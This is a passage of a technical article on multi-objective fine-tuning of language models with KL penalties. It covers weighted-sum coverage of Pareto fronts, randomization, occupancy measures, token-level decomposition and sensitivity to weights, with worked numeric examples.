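Best-of-n sampling avoids the retuning. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest weighted reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) notes that the resulting policy's divergence from the reference is at most log n for any reward, so the same n caps the divergence for every choice of weights. For responses of length m and a divergence budget of mδ, the paper sets n = exp(mδ). It proves, under assumptions on the model and the reward, that the divergence between the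 best-of-n policy and the tilted policy, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

### A Gaussian example

An example with normally distributed rewards shows how far the fronts can differ. Suppose that under the reference policy two rewards have mean zero, variances 4 and 1, and covariance 1.5. This requires infinitely many responses, but the formulas carry over. Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean and leaves its covariance matrix unchanged, so

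E[r_1] = 4λ_1 + 1.5λ_2,

E[r_2] = 1.5λ_1 + λ_2,

KL = 2λ_1² + 1.5λ_1λ_2 + 0.5λ_2².

For small λ, these formulas approximate the effect of tilting any reference policy whose rewards have the same means and covariances.

| Weights | β used in training | Expected rewards | KL divergence | Penalized values at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4, 1.5 | 2 | 2, −0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2.75, 1.25 | 1 | 1.75, 0.25 |
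| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 3.89, 1.77 | 2 | 1.89, −0.23 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 3, 2 | 2 | 1, 0 |

At β = 1, putting all the weight on objective 1 gives a policy with an expected second reward of 1.5, while putting all the weight on objective 2 gives a policy with an expected second reward of 1. The first policy is better on both expected rewards, but it has four times the divergence. Its penalized values are (2, −0.5) and the second policy's are (1, 0.5), so neither policy dominates the other once the penalty is included.

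Shifting a small amount of weight from objective 2 to objective 1, which raises λ_1 and lowers λ_2 equally, changes the expected second reward in proportion to the covariance of the two rewards minus the variance of the second. This difference is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the shift increases the expected reward on objective 2. The first reward has twice the standard deviation of the second and a correlation of 0.75 with it, so at the same β, training on the first reward changes the policy much more and raises the second reward as well.

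Within a KL budget of 2, weights (1, 0) still give (4, 1.5), but weights (0, 1) now need β = 0.5 and give (3, 2). Moving all the weight to objective 2 therefore raises that objective by 0.5 and lowers the other by 1, as one would expect. In this example, the β that meets a budget of K is the standard deviation of the weighted reward divided by √(2K), so it falls from 1 to 0.71 to 0.5 as weight moves to the less variable reward.

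The policy with expected rewards (3, 2) is on the front for a budget of 2, but it is not on the fixed-penalty front for β = 1. Its penalized values at β = 1 are (1, 0), and the policy from weights (0, 1) dominates it with (1, 0.5). That second policy is far from the front for a budget of 2 because it uses only a quarter of the budget. Both policies are on the reward–KL front.

The example also shows that a negative weight means the policy diverges further in order to lower a reward. The least-divergence policy with expected rewards of exactly (4, 1) has λ ≈ (1.43, −1.14) and a divergence of 2.29. A divergence of 2 is enough for (4, 1.5), which has the same first reward and a higher second one.

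The fixed-penalty front also depends on the units of the individual rewards, because β sets an exchange rate between divergence and each reward. If developers double the second reward and leave β at 1, weights (0, 1) produce the tilt that used to require β = 0.5, with a divergence of 2. In the original units, the policies on the front used to have λ on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and now have it on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 2). The two segments share only the endpoint (1, 0). The budget front and the reward–KL front stay the same, apart from the relabelled axis, because rescaling one reward by a positive number does not change which policies dominate which.

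Mixing the rewards with one another has a larger effect. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* considers learned rewards that may differ from the true ones by a linear transformation. Weights that are non-negative and sum to one for the true rewards may lose these properties when converted to weights on the learned rewards. Searching only over learned-reward weights that have these properties can therefore cover a different part of the front.

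### Removing the penalty

Training without a KL penalty aims at the no-penalty front. In the Gaussian example, this front is empty because larger tilts keep increasing both rewards. With finitely many responses, the front consists of corners and flat faces. In the three-response example, it is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which mixtures of a and b attain.

Gans shows that as the penalty shrinks, the policy concentrates on the responses that maximize the weighted reward. In the three-response example, the policy therefore has only three possible limits when the weights are fixed. It converges to a if w_1 is larger than w_2, and to b if w_2 is larger. If the weights are equal, it approaches an even split between a and b, because the reference gives them equal probability.

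To approach other points on the segment, the weights must change along with β. For example, a policy that gives a with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.3 has odds of 7 to 3. The odds of a to b in a tilted policy are exp((w_1 − w_2)/β), so the difference between the weights must be about 0.85β. At β = 0.1, w_1 is 0.542 and response c still has probability 0.14. At β = 0.01, w_1 is 0.504 and c has almost disappeared. With no penalty, every point on the segment scores the same at equal weights, so the objective does not determine which mixture training will find.

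Large KL budgets produce the same kind of tie. With a budget of 0.6 and equal weights, all mixtures of a and b in which a has a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 fit within the budget and have the highest possible weighted reward. The budget front includes all of them, but no positive β selects them at equal weights.

Setting a weight to zero can also lead to a limit that is not on the no-penalty front. In Qiu and colleagues' example, the tilt for weights (1, 0) splits its probability equally between the two actions that tie on the first reward, however small β is. As β goes to zero, the tilt therefore approaches a policy worse than always choosing the better of the two actions.

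### Plots that show only the rewards

This matters when reading published results, because many plots show two expected rewards and leave out the KL divergence. For example, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) compares a KL-regularized policy with the reference policy and the Pareto frontier in reward space.

If we train policies for the Gaussian example at β = 1 with different weights and plot their expected rewards, the points are (1.5 + 2.5w_1, 1 + 0.5w_1). They form a straight line that slopes upwards, so the policy for weights (1, 0) dominates all the others in the plot. Every policy on the line is still optimal for its weights, and the two objectives conflict when we compare policies with equal divergence, although the plot alone could suggest otherwise.

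If one method's points lie above and to the right of another's in a plot of rewards, the method may have found better trade-offs or just moved further from the reference model. A dent or gap in the plot is also weak evidence against linear weighting when the divergence from the reference model varies from point to point. A fair plot would compare policies at equal divergence, add divergence as another axis, or use the penalized values.

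Jiang and colleagues report their results with and without the KL term. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for factual faithfulness, and β = 0.05. They scored each front by its hypervolume, which is the area it dominates relative to a fixed point. Evenly spaced weights scored 3.76 with the KL term included and 4.00 on the rewards alone, while their method of choosing weights scored 4.03 and 4.24. Leaving out the KL term did not change which method scored higher.

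Yang and colleagues describe curves of expected reward against KL divergence, both averaged over prompts, as the usual way to compare methods on a single reward. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a plot to compare PPO with two variants that also penalize divergence from the current policy during training. On a helpfulness task, the variants achieved higher rewards at the same divergence, and the gap widened as the divergence grew. The exact front depends only on the reward and the reference model, and no training method can improve on it. So if the divergence is measured from the initial model throughout, standard PPO fell short of the exact front by at least that gap.

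### Many prompts

With many prompts, a policy can be Pareto-optimal on every prompt and still not be Pareto-optimal on average. By the flat-surface argument, a policy that is Pareto-optimal on average maximizes a single weighted sum for all prompts, so it uses the same weights on every prompt, except where different weights give the same tilt, as when the two rewards differ by a constant.

Suppose there are two equally common prompts and β = 1. On each prompt, the two rewards are independent under the reference policy and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. Under the optimal policy, each expected reward then equals its weight, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is half the sum of the squared weights.

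| Weights on prompt 1 | Weights on prompt 2 | Average expected rewards | Average KL | Average penalized values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Specializing by prompt gives the same average rewards as using equal weights, but with twice the divergence. Divergence grows with the square of the tilt, so two moderate tilts in different directions produce less divergence than one large tilt.

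Developers may still have good reasons to vary the weights, for instance to put more weight on harmlessness when a request is hazardous. Their objectives then differ from the plain averages. They can express the same preference with one set of weights by multiplying the harmlessness reward by a larger factor on hazardous prompts and adjusting the other rewards to match.

Limits on average rewards also lead to one set of weights. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) studies fine-tuning that maximizes one reward subject to constraints on others. The optimal policy is the solution for a single combined reward, in which each constraint has one multiplier for all prompts.

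The penalty strength must also be the same across prompts. Yang and colleagues give each prompt the same KL budget, so their tilt is stronger on prompts where the reward varies less. This is optimal if the limit applies to each prompt separately, but it does not give the best average reward for a given average divergence. Suppose a single reward is normally distributed on two equally common prompts, with mean zero on both and variances of 4 and 1. A budget of 0.5 on each prompt gives expected rewards of 2 and 1, which average 1.5. A common β of 1.58 gives divergences of 0.8 and 0.2, which also average 0.5, and raises the average reward to 1.58.

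## Why weighted sums miss solutions in finite-state decision problems

The warning about weighted sums comes from research on agents that act over many steps, such as robots and game players. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent is in one of finitely many states at each step and chooses one of finitely many actions. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A single prompt with a list of possible responses is the simplest case, with one state and one decision.

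With several objectives, each pair of state s and action a has a reward vector r(s, a). Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t. The value vector of a policy is its expected discounted total,

V(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

from a given starting state or a given distribution of starting states. A policy is stationary if its action probabilities depend only on the current state. It is history-dependent if they can also depend on everything that happened before.

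Linear weighting works as it does for single responses. The weighted sum w·V(π) is the value of π for the single reward w·r, so any algorithm for one reward can maximize it. With one reward, some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal. This standard result is part of what Grand-Clément (2026) calls the "fundamental theorem of MDPs" in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Algorithms can therefore ignore randomization without loss when there is one reward, but not when there are several.

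### Deep Sea Treasure

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) that weighted sums have fundamental limitations for finding Pareto-optimal policies. They supported this with three new test problems with known Pareto fronts. The usual illustration is Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark that Vamplew and coauthors devised.

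In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé describe a submarine that starts in the top left corner of a grid of 10 by 11 squares and moves one square at a time. Ten treasures lie on the seabed, and the more valuable ones are further away. The first objective is to find a valuable treasure and the second is to keep the trip short, so each step subtracts 1 from the second objective. The last column of the table shows the expected treasure value from choosing at random between the nearest treasure and the furthest one, with odds that give the same average number of steps.

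| Treasure | Fewest steps | Expected treasure from randomizing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 42 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 83 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 124 |

If the agent must always go to the same treasure, all ten possible trips are Pareto-optimal, because a more valuable treasure always takes longer to reach. But weighted sums select only the trips to the nearest and furthest treasures. With weight w on treasure, the furthest trip scores highest when w is above 18/141 (about 0.128), and the nearest when w is below it. At that value both score −0.7, while the trip to the treasure worth 50 scores −5.8.

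The last column shows why no other weights help. For each of the eight trips in between, some random choice between the two extremes takes equally long on average and brings back more treasure. The weighted score of that random choice is an average of the two extremes' scores, so at least one extreme must score higher than the trip in between.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the experiment with current software. They used an algorithm from Van Moffaert and colleagues that estimates the future reward on each objective for each state and action. In each state it takes the action with the highest weighted estimate, except when it explores at random during training. Shah and Jeewa trained it with 11 weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, for 400,000 time steps each, and averaged the results over 10 runs. Linear weighting ended with two of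 the ten solutions, the nearest and furthest treasures, whose value vectors were (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64) at a discount factor of 0.9.

Shah and Jeewa suggest that weighted sums may be biased towards certain regions of the solution space, and they observe that the algorithm found other solutions during training but did not keep them. Both would be expected if training succeeded. At a discount factor of 0.9, the exact optimum is the nearest treasure for the four weightings that put at most 0.3 on treasure and the furthest one for the other seven, so a perfect algorithm would also have ended with two solutions.

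They compared linear weighting with Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated value vectors for each state and action instead of using weights. Pareto Q-learning found nine solutions, including every Pareto-optimal one. The only solution it missed, the treasure worth 24, is not Pareto-optimal with this discounting. Its value vector is (6.78, −7.46), and the treasure worth 16 is better on both objectives at (6.89, −6.13). The hypervolume, or dominated area, differed little between the methods. It was 777.66 for the two solutions from linear weighting, or 97 percent of the 801.84 for the full front.

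### What goes wrong without randomization

Likewise, in the example with three responses, no weights select c, but a fair coin flip between a and b dominates it. Weighted sums therefore miss a Pareto-optimal solution here only if randomized policies are excluded.

In Deep Sea Treasure the agent needs to randomize only once. The nearest treasure is one step from the start, and the shortest route to the furthest one begins with a different move and never returns to the start. A stationary policy can therefore randomize its first move and act deterministically afterwards. If it heads for the furthest treasure with probability 13/18 and the nearest otherwise, it averages 14 steps and collects treasure worth 89.8 on average, compared with 50 for the deterministic 14-step route.

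*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu et al.) gives an example with two states. In state 1 the agent can choose a reward of (1, 5) or (5, 1), and in state 2 it can choose (10, 1) or (5, 2), so there are four deterministic policies. Whatever the agent chooses, it is equally likely to be in either state at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a start in state 1, the expected discounted number of visits is 1.5 for state 1 and 0.5 for state 2 under every policy.

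| Reward taken in state 1 | Reward taken in state 2 | Value vector | Weights on objective 1 that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | 4, 8.5 | Up to 1/6 |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | 6.5, 8 | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | 12.5, 2 | 1/2 and above |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | 10, 2.5 | None |

None of these policies dominates another, but weighted sums never select the last one because a stochastic policy, with value vector (10.4, 4.1), does better on both objectives. The stochastic policy always takes (10, 1) in state 2, and in state 1 it takes (5, 1) with probability 0.65 and (1, 5) otherwise.

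The Pareto front for stochastic policies consists of two straight segments, from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8) and from there to (12.5, 2). On this front, deterministic policies reach only the three endpoints. Lu and colleagues conclude that almost all Pareto-optimal value vectors require randomization, and that algorithms which favour deterministic policies therefore exclude most of the front whatever the weights. Shah and Jeewa tested an algorithm of this kind, since after training it takes the highest-scoring action in each state.

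### The convexity theorems

Lu and colleagues prove that the value vectors of stationary policies form a convex set for any finite number of states and actions. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum with non-negative weights. According to Lu and colleagues, researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was irregular, which was the main reason they thought weighted sums could not find every Pareto-optimal policy.

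Their main proof shows that if a policy is not optimal for any weights, one can change it slightly, possibly in several states at once, to move its value vector in any desired direction. One can then start from one such policy and follow the straight line to the value vector of another. Every point on that line is the value vector of some policy, as convexity requires.

Much of this was already available in other fields. Lu and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Kallenberg that implies convexity, and base a second proof on it. They also cite Feinberg and Shwartz, who in 1995 proved convexity and the link to weighted sums for policies that can change over time. Vamplew and coauthors themselves found similar results for policies that pick one of several deterministic policies at random. Lu and colleagues' contribution was to treat stationary stochastic policies, which modern algorithms usually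 look for, and to conclude that linear weighting is not what prevents these algorithms from finding the front.

For problems with a fixed number of steps, the convex set is the polytope that Qiu and colleagues describe, so the front is made of flat pieces, as in the two-state example. They also show that the theorem does not extend to deterministic policies, because some Pareto-optimal deterministic policies may not maximize any weighted sum. Their counterexample has one state and a few actions, like the case of response c.

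Vamplew and colleagues' warning is therefore compatible with the theorem of Lu and colleagues, because the warning holds for deterministic policies and the theorem for stochastic ones. Language models normally sample their responses, which makes their policies stochastic, so a paper that cites the warning for language models misapplies it.

The theorems compare policies from one starting state or one distribution of starting states. The answer can change if a policy counts as better only when it is at least as good from every state. In the two-state example, the policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 has value vector (8.25, 5.25) from state 1, and another policy achieves (8.9, 5.6). But from state 2, the other policy lowers the second objective from 3.75 to 3.2. Lu and colleagues show that no policy improves on the equal-probability policy from both states, although no single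 pair of weights selects it. In the same way, with many prompts, a policy can be Pareto-optimal on every prompt but not on average. Fine-tuning averages over a distribution of prompts, so the relevant comparison is the one over a distribution of starting states.

### Occupancy measures

The shortest proof of convexity describes a policy by what it does on average instead of by its action probabilities. The occupancy measure of a policy is

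μ(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

the discounted number of times that the policy is in state s and takes action a. The value vector is then a sum over states and actions,

V(π) = Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r(s, a),

which is linear in μ.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the agent can only leave states that it has reached. Let p_0(s′) be the probability of starting in state s′, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability of moving there from s after action a. The discounted number of visits to s′ must satisfy

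Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a).

The right-hand side counts starts in s′ and arrivals there from other steps. Grand-Clément shows that these equations, together with μ ≥ 0, describe the occupancy measures exactly. Dividing any solution μ(s, a) by its sum over actions in state s gives a stationary policy. If that sum is zero, the policy never visits s and can do anything there.

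The equations and inequalities are linear, so the occupancy measures form a polytope. The value vectors are a linear image of this polytope, so they form one too. The corners of the occupancy polytope correspond to stationary deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so a single reward always has a deterministic optimum. The set of value vectors is the smallest convex set that contains the values of the deterministic policies. The occupancy measures of history-dependent policies satisfy the same equations and inequalities, so these policies add no new value vectors.

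Averaging occupancy measures is different from averaging action probabilities. Suppose that an agent can stop or continue, and if it continues, it faces the same choice once more. It earns a reward of 1 only by continuing both times, with no discounting. If it continues with probability x the first time and y the second time, its expected reward is xy. One policy always continues and earns 1, and another always stops and earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives x = y = 1/2 and an expected reward of 1/4. Averaging their occupancy measures gives x = 1/2 and y = 1, because the always-stop policy never reaches the second choice and so does not affect y. The resulting policy has an expected reward of 1/2, halfway between the two original policies.

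The set of attainable values is convex, but a policy's value need not be a concave function of its action probabilities, since it involves products of probabilities from different steps. This is why the older belief was plausible.

### Decision processes with a KL penalty

The same change of description works with a KL penalty. Suppose that every objective subtracts β times the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities and those of the reference policy in each state the agent visits, with the same discounting as the rewards. If μ(s) is the total of μ(s, a) over actions, then

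J_i = Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r_i(s, a) − β Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) log( μ(s, a) / (μ(s) π_ref(a | s)) ).

The reward term is linear in μ. The penalty is convex in μ by the log-sum inequality, which holds for any positive numbers:

(x + x′) log( (x + x′) / (y + y′) ) ≤ x log(x / y) + x′ log(x′ / y′).

Here x and x′ are the contributions of two policies to μ(s, a), and y and y′ are their contributions to μ(s) π_ref(a | s). Each penalized objective is therefore concave in μ. As with single responses, this makes the downward closure convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives.

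In the example with two stop-or-continue choices, let β = 0.1 and let the reference policy choose each action with probability 1/2.

| Policy | Expected reward | Penalty | Penalized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 1 | 0.139 | 0.861 |
| Always stop | 0 | 0.069 | −0.069 |
| Average of the action probabilities | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the occupancy measures | 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.465 |

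The two original values average 0.396. Averaging the action probabilities gives a lower value, so the objective is not concave in the policy. Averaging the occupancy measures gives a value 0.069 above that average.

Jiang and colleagues use this description to bring KL-regularized reinforcement learning under their general theorem, and say that it covers the alignment of language models with competing rewards. They treat the objectives as quantities to minimize, and write that the problem is generally non-convex in the policy but strongly convex in the occupancy measure. They require every state to receive at least some minimum share of the visits, which makes the relation between policies and occupancy measures one-to-one. Without this condition, two policies could differ only in states that neither visits, but they would have the same values, so the front would not change.

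### From responses to tokens

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each choice depends on the text so far. This is a decision process in which the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added.

Any distribution over complete responses can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. The probability of the next token is the probability that a response begins with the text so far plus that token, divided by the probability that it begins with the text so far. Multiplying these ratios along a response gives back its probability. If no response with positive probability begins with the text so far, the model never generates that text, so its next-token probabilities there don't matter.

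The KL penalty also splits into tokens. Write y_t for token t of a response and y_<t for the tokens before it. The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and

KL(π, π_ref) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(· | y_<t), π_ref(· | y_<t) ) ].

The expectation is over text that the policy itself writes.

The three-response example shows both facts. Suppose the detailed answer a and the vague answer c begin with the same token, while the refusal b begins with a different one. The equal-weight tilt at β = 0.1 assigns probability 0.422 to a, 0.155 to c and 0.422 to b. It therefore chooses the shared first token with probability 0.578 and then continues to a with probability 0.731, compared with 0.667 and 0.5 under the uniform reference. The first token contributes 0.017 to the divergence, and the later choice contributes 0.064 after multiplying by the probability of reaching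 it. The total is 0.081, the same as for complete responses.

The example also shows how a tilted policy sets a token's probability before the reward is known. It multiplies the token's reference probability by the average of exp(w·r/β) over the reference policy's completions of the text, then rescales. This average is (148.4 + 54.6)/2 = 101.5 for the shared first token and 148.4 for the refusal. The refusal's first token therefore becomes more likely than under the reference, even though a is as good as b for these weights.

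Mixing two language models requires the same care as the stop-or-continue example. To reproduce a coin flip between two models, Grand-Clément's construction for history-dependent policies averages their next-token probabilities with weights that depend on the text so far. Each model's weight is proportional to the probability that the flip picks it times the probability that it would write that text. If one model begins with "Sure" 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, then with a fair coin the first model's weight after "Sure" is 0.9. Using equal weights at every token would produce a different policy, which might begin like one model and finish like the other.

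For a single response, the token-level and response-level problems are the same if the KL terms are summed without discounting. A discount factor below one would penalize divergence less late in a response than early on, and the formula for the tilted policy would no longer be exact. The objectives would still be concave in the occupancy measure, so linear weighting would still reach the whole front.

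### Tools and conversations

In a conversation or a task with tools, the model writes only part of the transcript. It can influence the probabilities of user replies and tool outputs through what it writes, but it cannot set them. The policy can therefore produce only some of the possible distributions over complete transcripts.

The distributions over transcripts that policies can produce still form a convex set. The probability of a transcript is the product of the policy's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for everything else. Choosing between two policies by a coin flip leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged, and Grand-Clément's construction gives a single policy with the same distribution over transcripts. The environment's probabilities also cancel in the ratio of a transcript's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, so the KL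 divergence between the two transcript distributions is the sum of the divergences on the model's own tokens. The argument from concavity therefore still holds with transcripts in place of responses.

The formula for the optimal policy does not carry over. Suppose a model can answer directly, for a weighted reward of 0.5, or call a tool that succeeds half of the time, for a weighted reward of 1 on success and 0 on failure. The reference policy does each with probability 1/2, and β = 0.1. Multiplying the probability of each transcript by exp(w·r/β) and normalizing would make a tool call 98.7 percent likely, but only by making the tool succeed almost every time, which the model cannot do. Both options have an expected weighted reward of 0.5, so the optimal policy matches the reference policy and calls the tool half of the time.

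The correct calculation works backwards from the end. At each point, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of an action by exp(Q/β), where Q is the weighted reward for the action plus the expected penalized value of what follows, averaged over the environment's replies. The solution for given weights is still unique at every point the conversation can reach, so weighted sums have the same coverage as before.

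Objectives may also be measured in different environments. Developers might score helpfulness in conversations with ordinary users and harmlessness in conversations with people who try to provoke bad answers. The probabilities of users' replies then differ between objectives, so a single occupancy measure no longer determines all the values. Grand-Clément proves that the value vectors of stationary policies may then fail to form a convex set, but that those of history-dependent policies always form one. A language model that reads the whole conversation is history-dependent, so weights still reach the front. This remains true with a KL penalty, because mixing two policies cannot raise the penalty above the average of their penalties in any environment. However, finding the best policy for given weights can be much harder. Grand-Clément notes that the problem is NP-hard even for two equally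 weighted objectives, so no efficient method is known for the general case.

The set of achievable expected rewards may not be convex if the agent forgets its earlier choices. Suppose an agent has to choose left or right twice and cannot tell whether it is choosing for the first or the second time. It receives (1, 0) for going left twice, (0, 1) for going right twice, and nothing otherwise. If it goes left with probability x each time, its expected rewards are (x², (1 − x)²). No value of x dominates another, but weighted sums select only x = 0 and x = 1. Choosing x = 0.5 gives (0.25, 0.25), whereas an agent that tossed a coin once and remembered the result for both choices would get (0.5, 0.5) in expectation.

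This agent can randomize freely, so allowing randomization is not always enough to keep weighted sums from missing solutions. The theorem of Lu and colleagues does not apply because the policy cannot see the full state. In this example, keeping a short record of the agent's earlier choices would remove the problem. A language-model agent could have a similar problem if it drops or summarizes the early part of a long task and loses some of its own earlier choices.

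### When a policy has to be deterministic

There are good reasons to require a deterministic policy. In Grand-Clément's health care example, the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. A stochastic policy could randomly give different treatments to two patients in the same condition, which is hard to explain to practitioners. Someone who audits a system may also want the same input to always give the same output. In such cases, the failure that Vamplew and colleagues described is real, and randomizing does not solve it even though it would give better averages.

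Developers often run language models deterministically too, by setting the sampling temperature to zero so the model chooses the most likely token at each step. In the three-response example with a uniform reference, this turns every tilted policy into one that always gives a or always gives b. A developer who wants c would have to use another method, such as Tchebycheff weighting, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable rewards. Qiu and colleagues show that Tchebycheff weighting can find all Pareto-optimal policies even when they have to be deterministic, but they leave open how to design efficient algorithms for that case.

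Deterministic policies are much less limited when the objectives are averages over many prompts. With two equally common prompts like the one in the example, a deterministic policy can give a on one and b on the other. Its average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which beats giving c on both. With 100 such prompts, deterministic policies can reach points along the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) at steps of 0.01 in each reward. So for any policy that uses c, some deterministic policy that uses only a and b is at least as good on the first objective and at most 0.01 worse on the second.

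Real prompts also differ in how much the response can improve each objective. As the weights change, the best deterministic response changes on some prompts before others, so a sweep over the weights produces many compromises. In Deep Sea Treasure, every episode starts from the same square and presents the same choice, so a deterministic policy has no such variation to use.

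## What the KL penalty adds to randomization

Randomization makes the problem convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some linear weighting of the rewards. The KL penalty makes the optimum for each weighting unique and makes it change gradually as the weights change.

The KL penalty cannot replace randomization. In the example with three responses and a uniform reference, every policy that always gives the same response has a divergence of log 3 from the reference. The penalty therefore lowers the value of each of these policies by 0.110, and maximizing a weighted sum still never selects response c.

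| | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic policies | Weights can miss Pareto-optimal policies | Weights can still miss them |
| Stochastic policies | Weights reach the whole front, with ties and jumps | Each weight vector gives one policy, which changes continuously |

### Ties and jumps

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the ties with a choice between two actions, or arms. The first arm has rewards (0.2, 0.8) and the second has (0.8, 0.2). A policy is the probability p of choosing the first arm, and its expected rewards are (0.8 − 0.6p, 0.2 + 0.6p). Every policy is Pareto-optimal, because changing p always raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

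The weighted reward of the first arm exceeds that of the second by 0.6(1 − 2w_1). Without a penalty, the best policy always chooses the first arm if w_1 is below 0.5 and the second if w_1 is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all policies tie. Linear weighting still reaches the whole front, as the convexity theorem guarantees, but the points between the two ends are optimal only when w_1 = 0.5.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that linear weights give poor control over the solution, because a developer would have to find all the maximizers for one weight vector. They prefer Tchebycheff weighting, which gives each point on this front its own weights. Ignoring a small constant in their definition, Tchebycheff weights (w_1, w_2) select p = w_2 here.

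A KL penalty also breaks the tie. With a uniform reference, the optimal probability of the first arm is

p = σ( 0.6(1 − 2w_1)/β ),

where σ is the logistic function.

| Weight on objective 1 | p with no penalty | p at β = 0.01 | p at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | above 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 1 | above 0.9999 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 1 | above 0.9999 | 0.77 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

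Any positive β removes the tie, but when β is small, p still changes almost abruptly as w_1 varies. At β = 0.1, p falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as w_1 rises from 0.32 to 0.68. At β = 0.01, the same drop occurs between 0.482 and 0.518, so a developer who wants a compromise has to set the weights to about three decimal places.

### How fast the policy can change

The formula for a policy's shortfall gives a general limit on this sensitivity. Take two weight vectors w and w′, write down the shortfall of π_w′ under w and of π_w under w′, and add the two. The penalties cancel because both weight vectors sum to one, which leaves

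β KL(π_w′, π_w) + β KL(π_w, π_w′) = (w − w′)·( E_{π_w}[r] − E_{π_w′}[r] ).

Let d be the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any set of responses, and let R be the range of (w − w′)·r(y) over the responses, meaning its highest value minus its lowest. The right-hand side is at most dR. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence on the left is at least 2d². So 4βd² ≤ dR, and therefore

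d ≤ R/(4β).

Small changes in the weights thus produce small changes in the policy, and the policy becomes more sensitive to the weights as β shrinks. In the two-arm example, R is 1.2 times the change in w_1, so p changes at most 0.3/β times as fast as w_1. The logistic curve reaches this slope at equal weights, so the constant cannot be smaller.

The bound also shows how well a finite sweep covers the front. With 11 evenly spaced weights, every possible weight is within 0.05 of a weight in the sweep. At β = 0.1, every Pareto-optimal policy in the example therefore has a p within 0.15 of the p of some policy that the sweep finds. The same guarantee at β = 0.01 would require about ten times as many weights.

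### Adding a concave term on purpose

Lu and colleagues found the same difficulty in multi-step decision problems. In their two-state example, a stochastic policy can be optimal only when the weight on the first objective is exactly 1/6 or 1/2, and a tiny error in the weights makes the optimum deterministic again. Training a network that takes the weights as an input also becomes unstable, because the values it has to learn change abruptly with the weights.

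Lu and colleagues' remedy is to add αf(π(s)) to every objective's reward in each state s, where α sets the strength of the added term. The function f is strongly concave in the action probabilities, so it curves downwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. The KL penalty is the case f = −KL(π, π_ref) with α = β. Lu and colleagues use the entropy of the action probabilities as f, which equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy.

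Their Proposition 5 is the result mentioned earlier, that with such a term the optimal values are unique, change continuously with the weights and cover the whole front. To prove uniqueness, suppose two policies with different values are both optimal for the same weights. They must differ in some state the agent can reach. Averaging their action probabilities there loses no weighted reward and strictly raises f, so neither policy was optimal.

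To show that the weights reach the whole front, the proof treats each distribution over actions as a single action, so that the convexity theorem applies. An agent could then randomize between distributions, but using their average is at least as good because f is concave. The optimal values vary continuously with the weights because each choice of weights has only one optimal value vector. As the weights approach a limit, the optimal values can only approach the vector that is optimal for the limiting weights.

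Lu and colleagues built an algorithm on this result, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL). One network estimates future rewards and another chooses actions, and both take the reward weights as an input. Each training step draws a weight vector and optimizes the weighted reward with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method with an entropy bonus.

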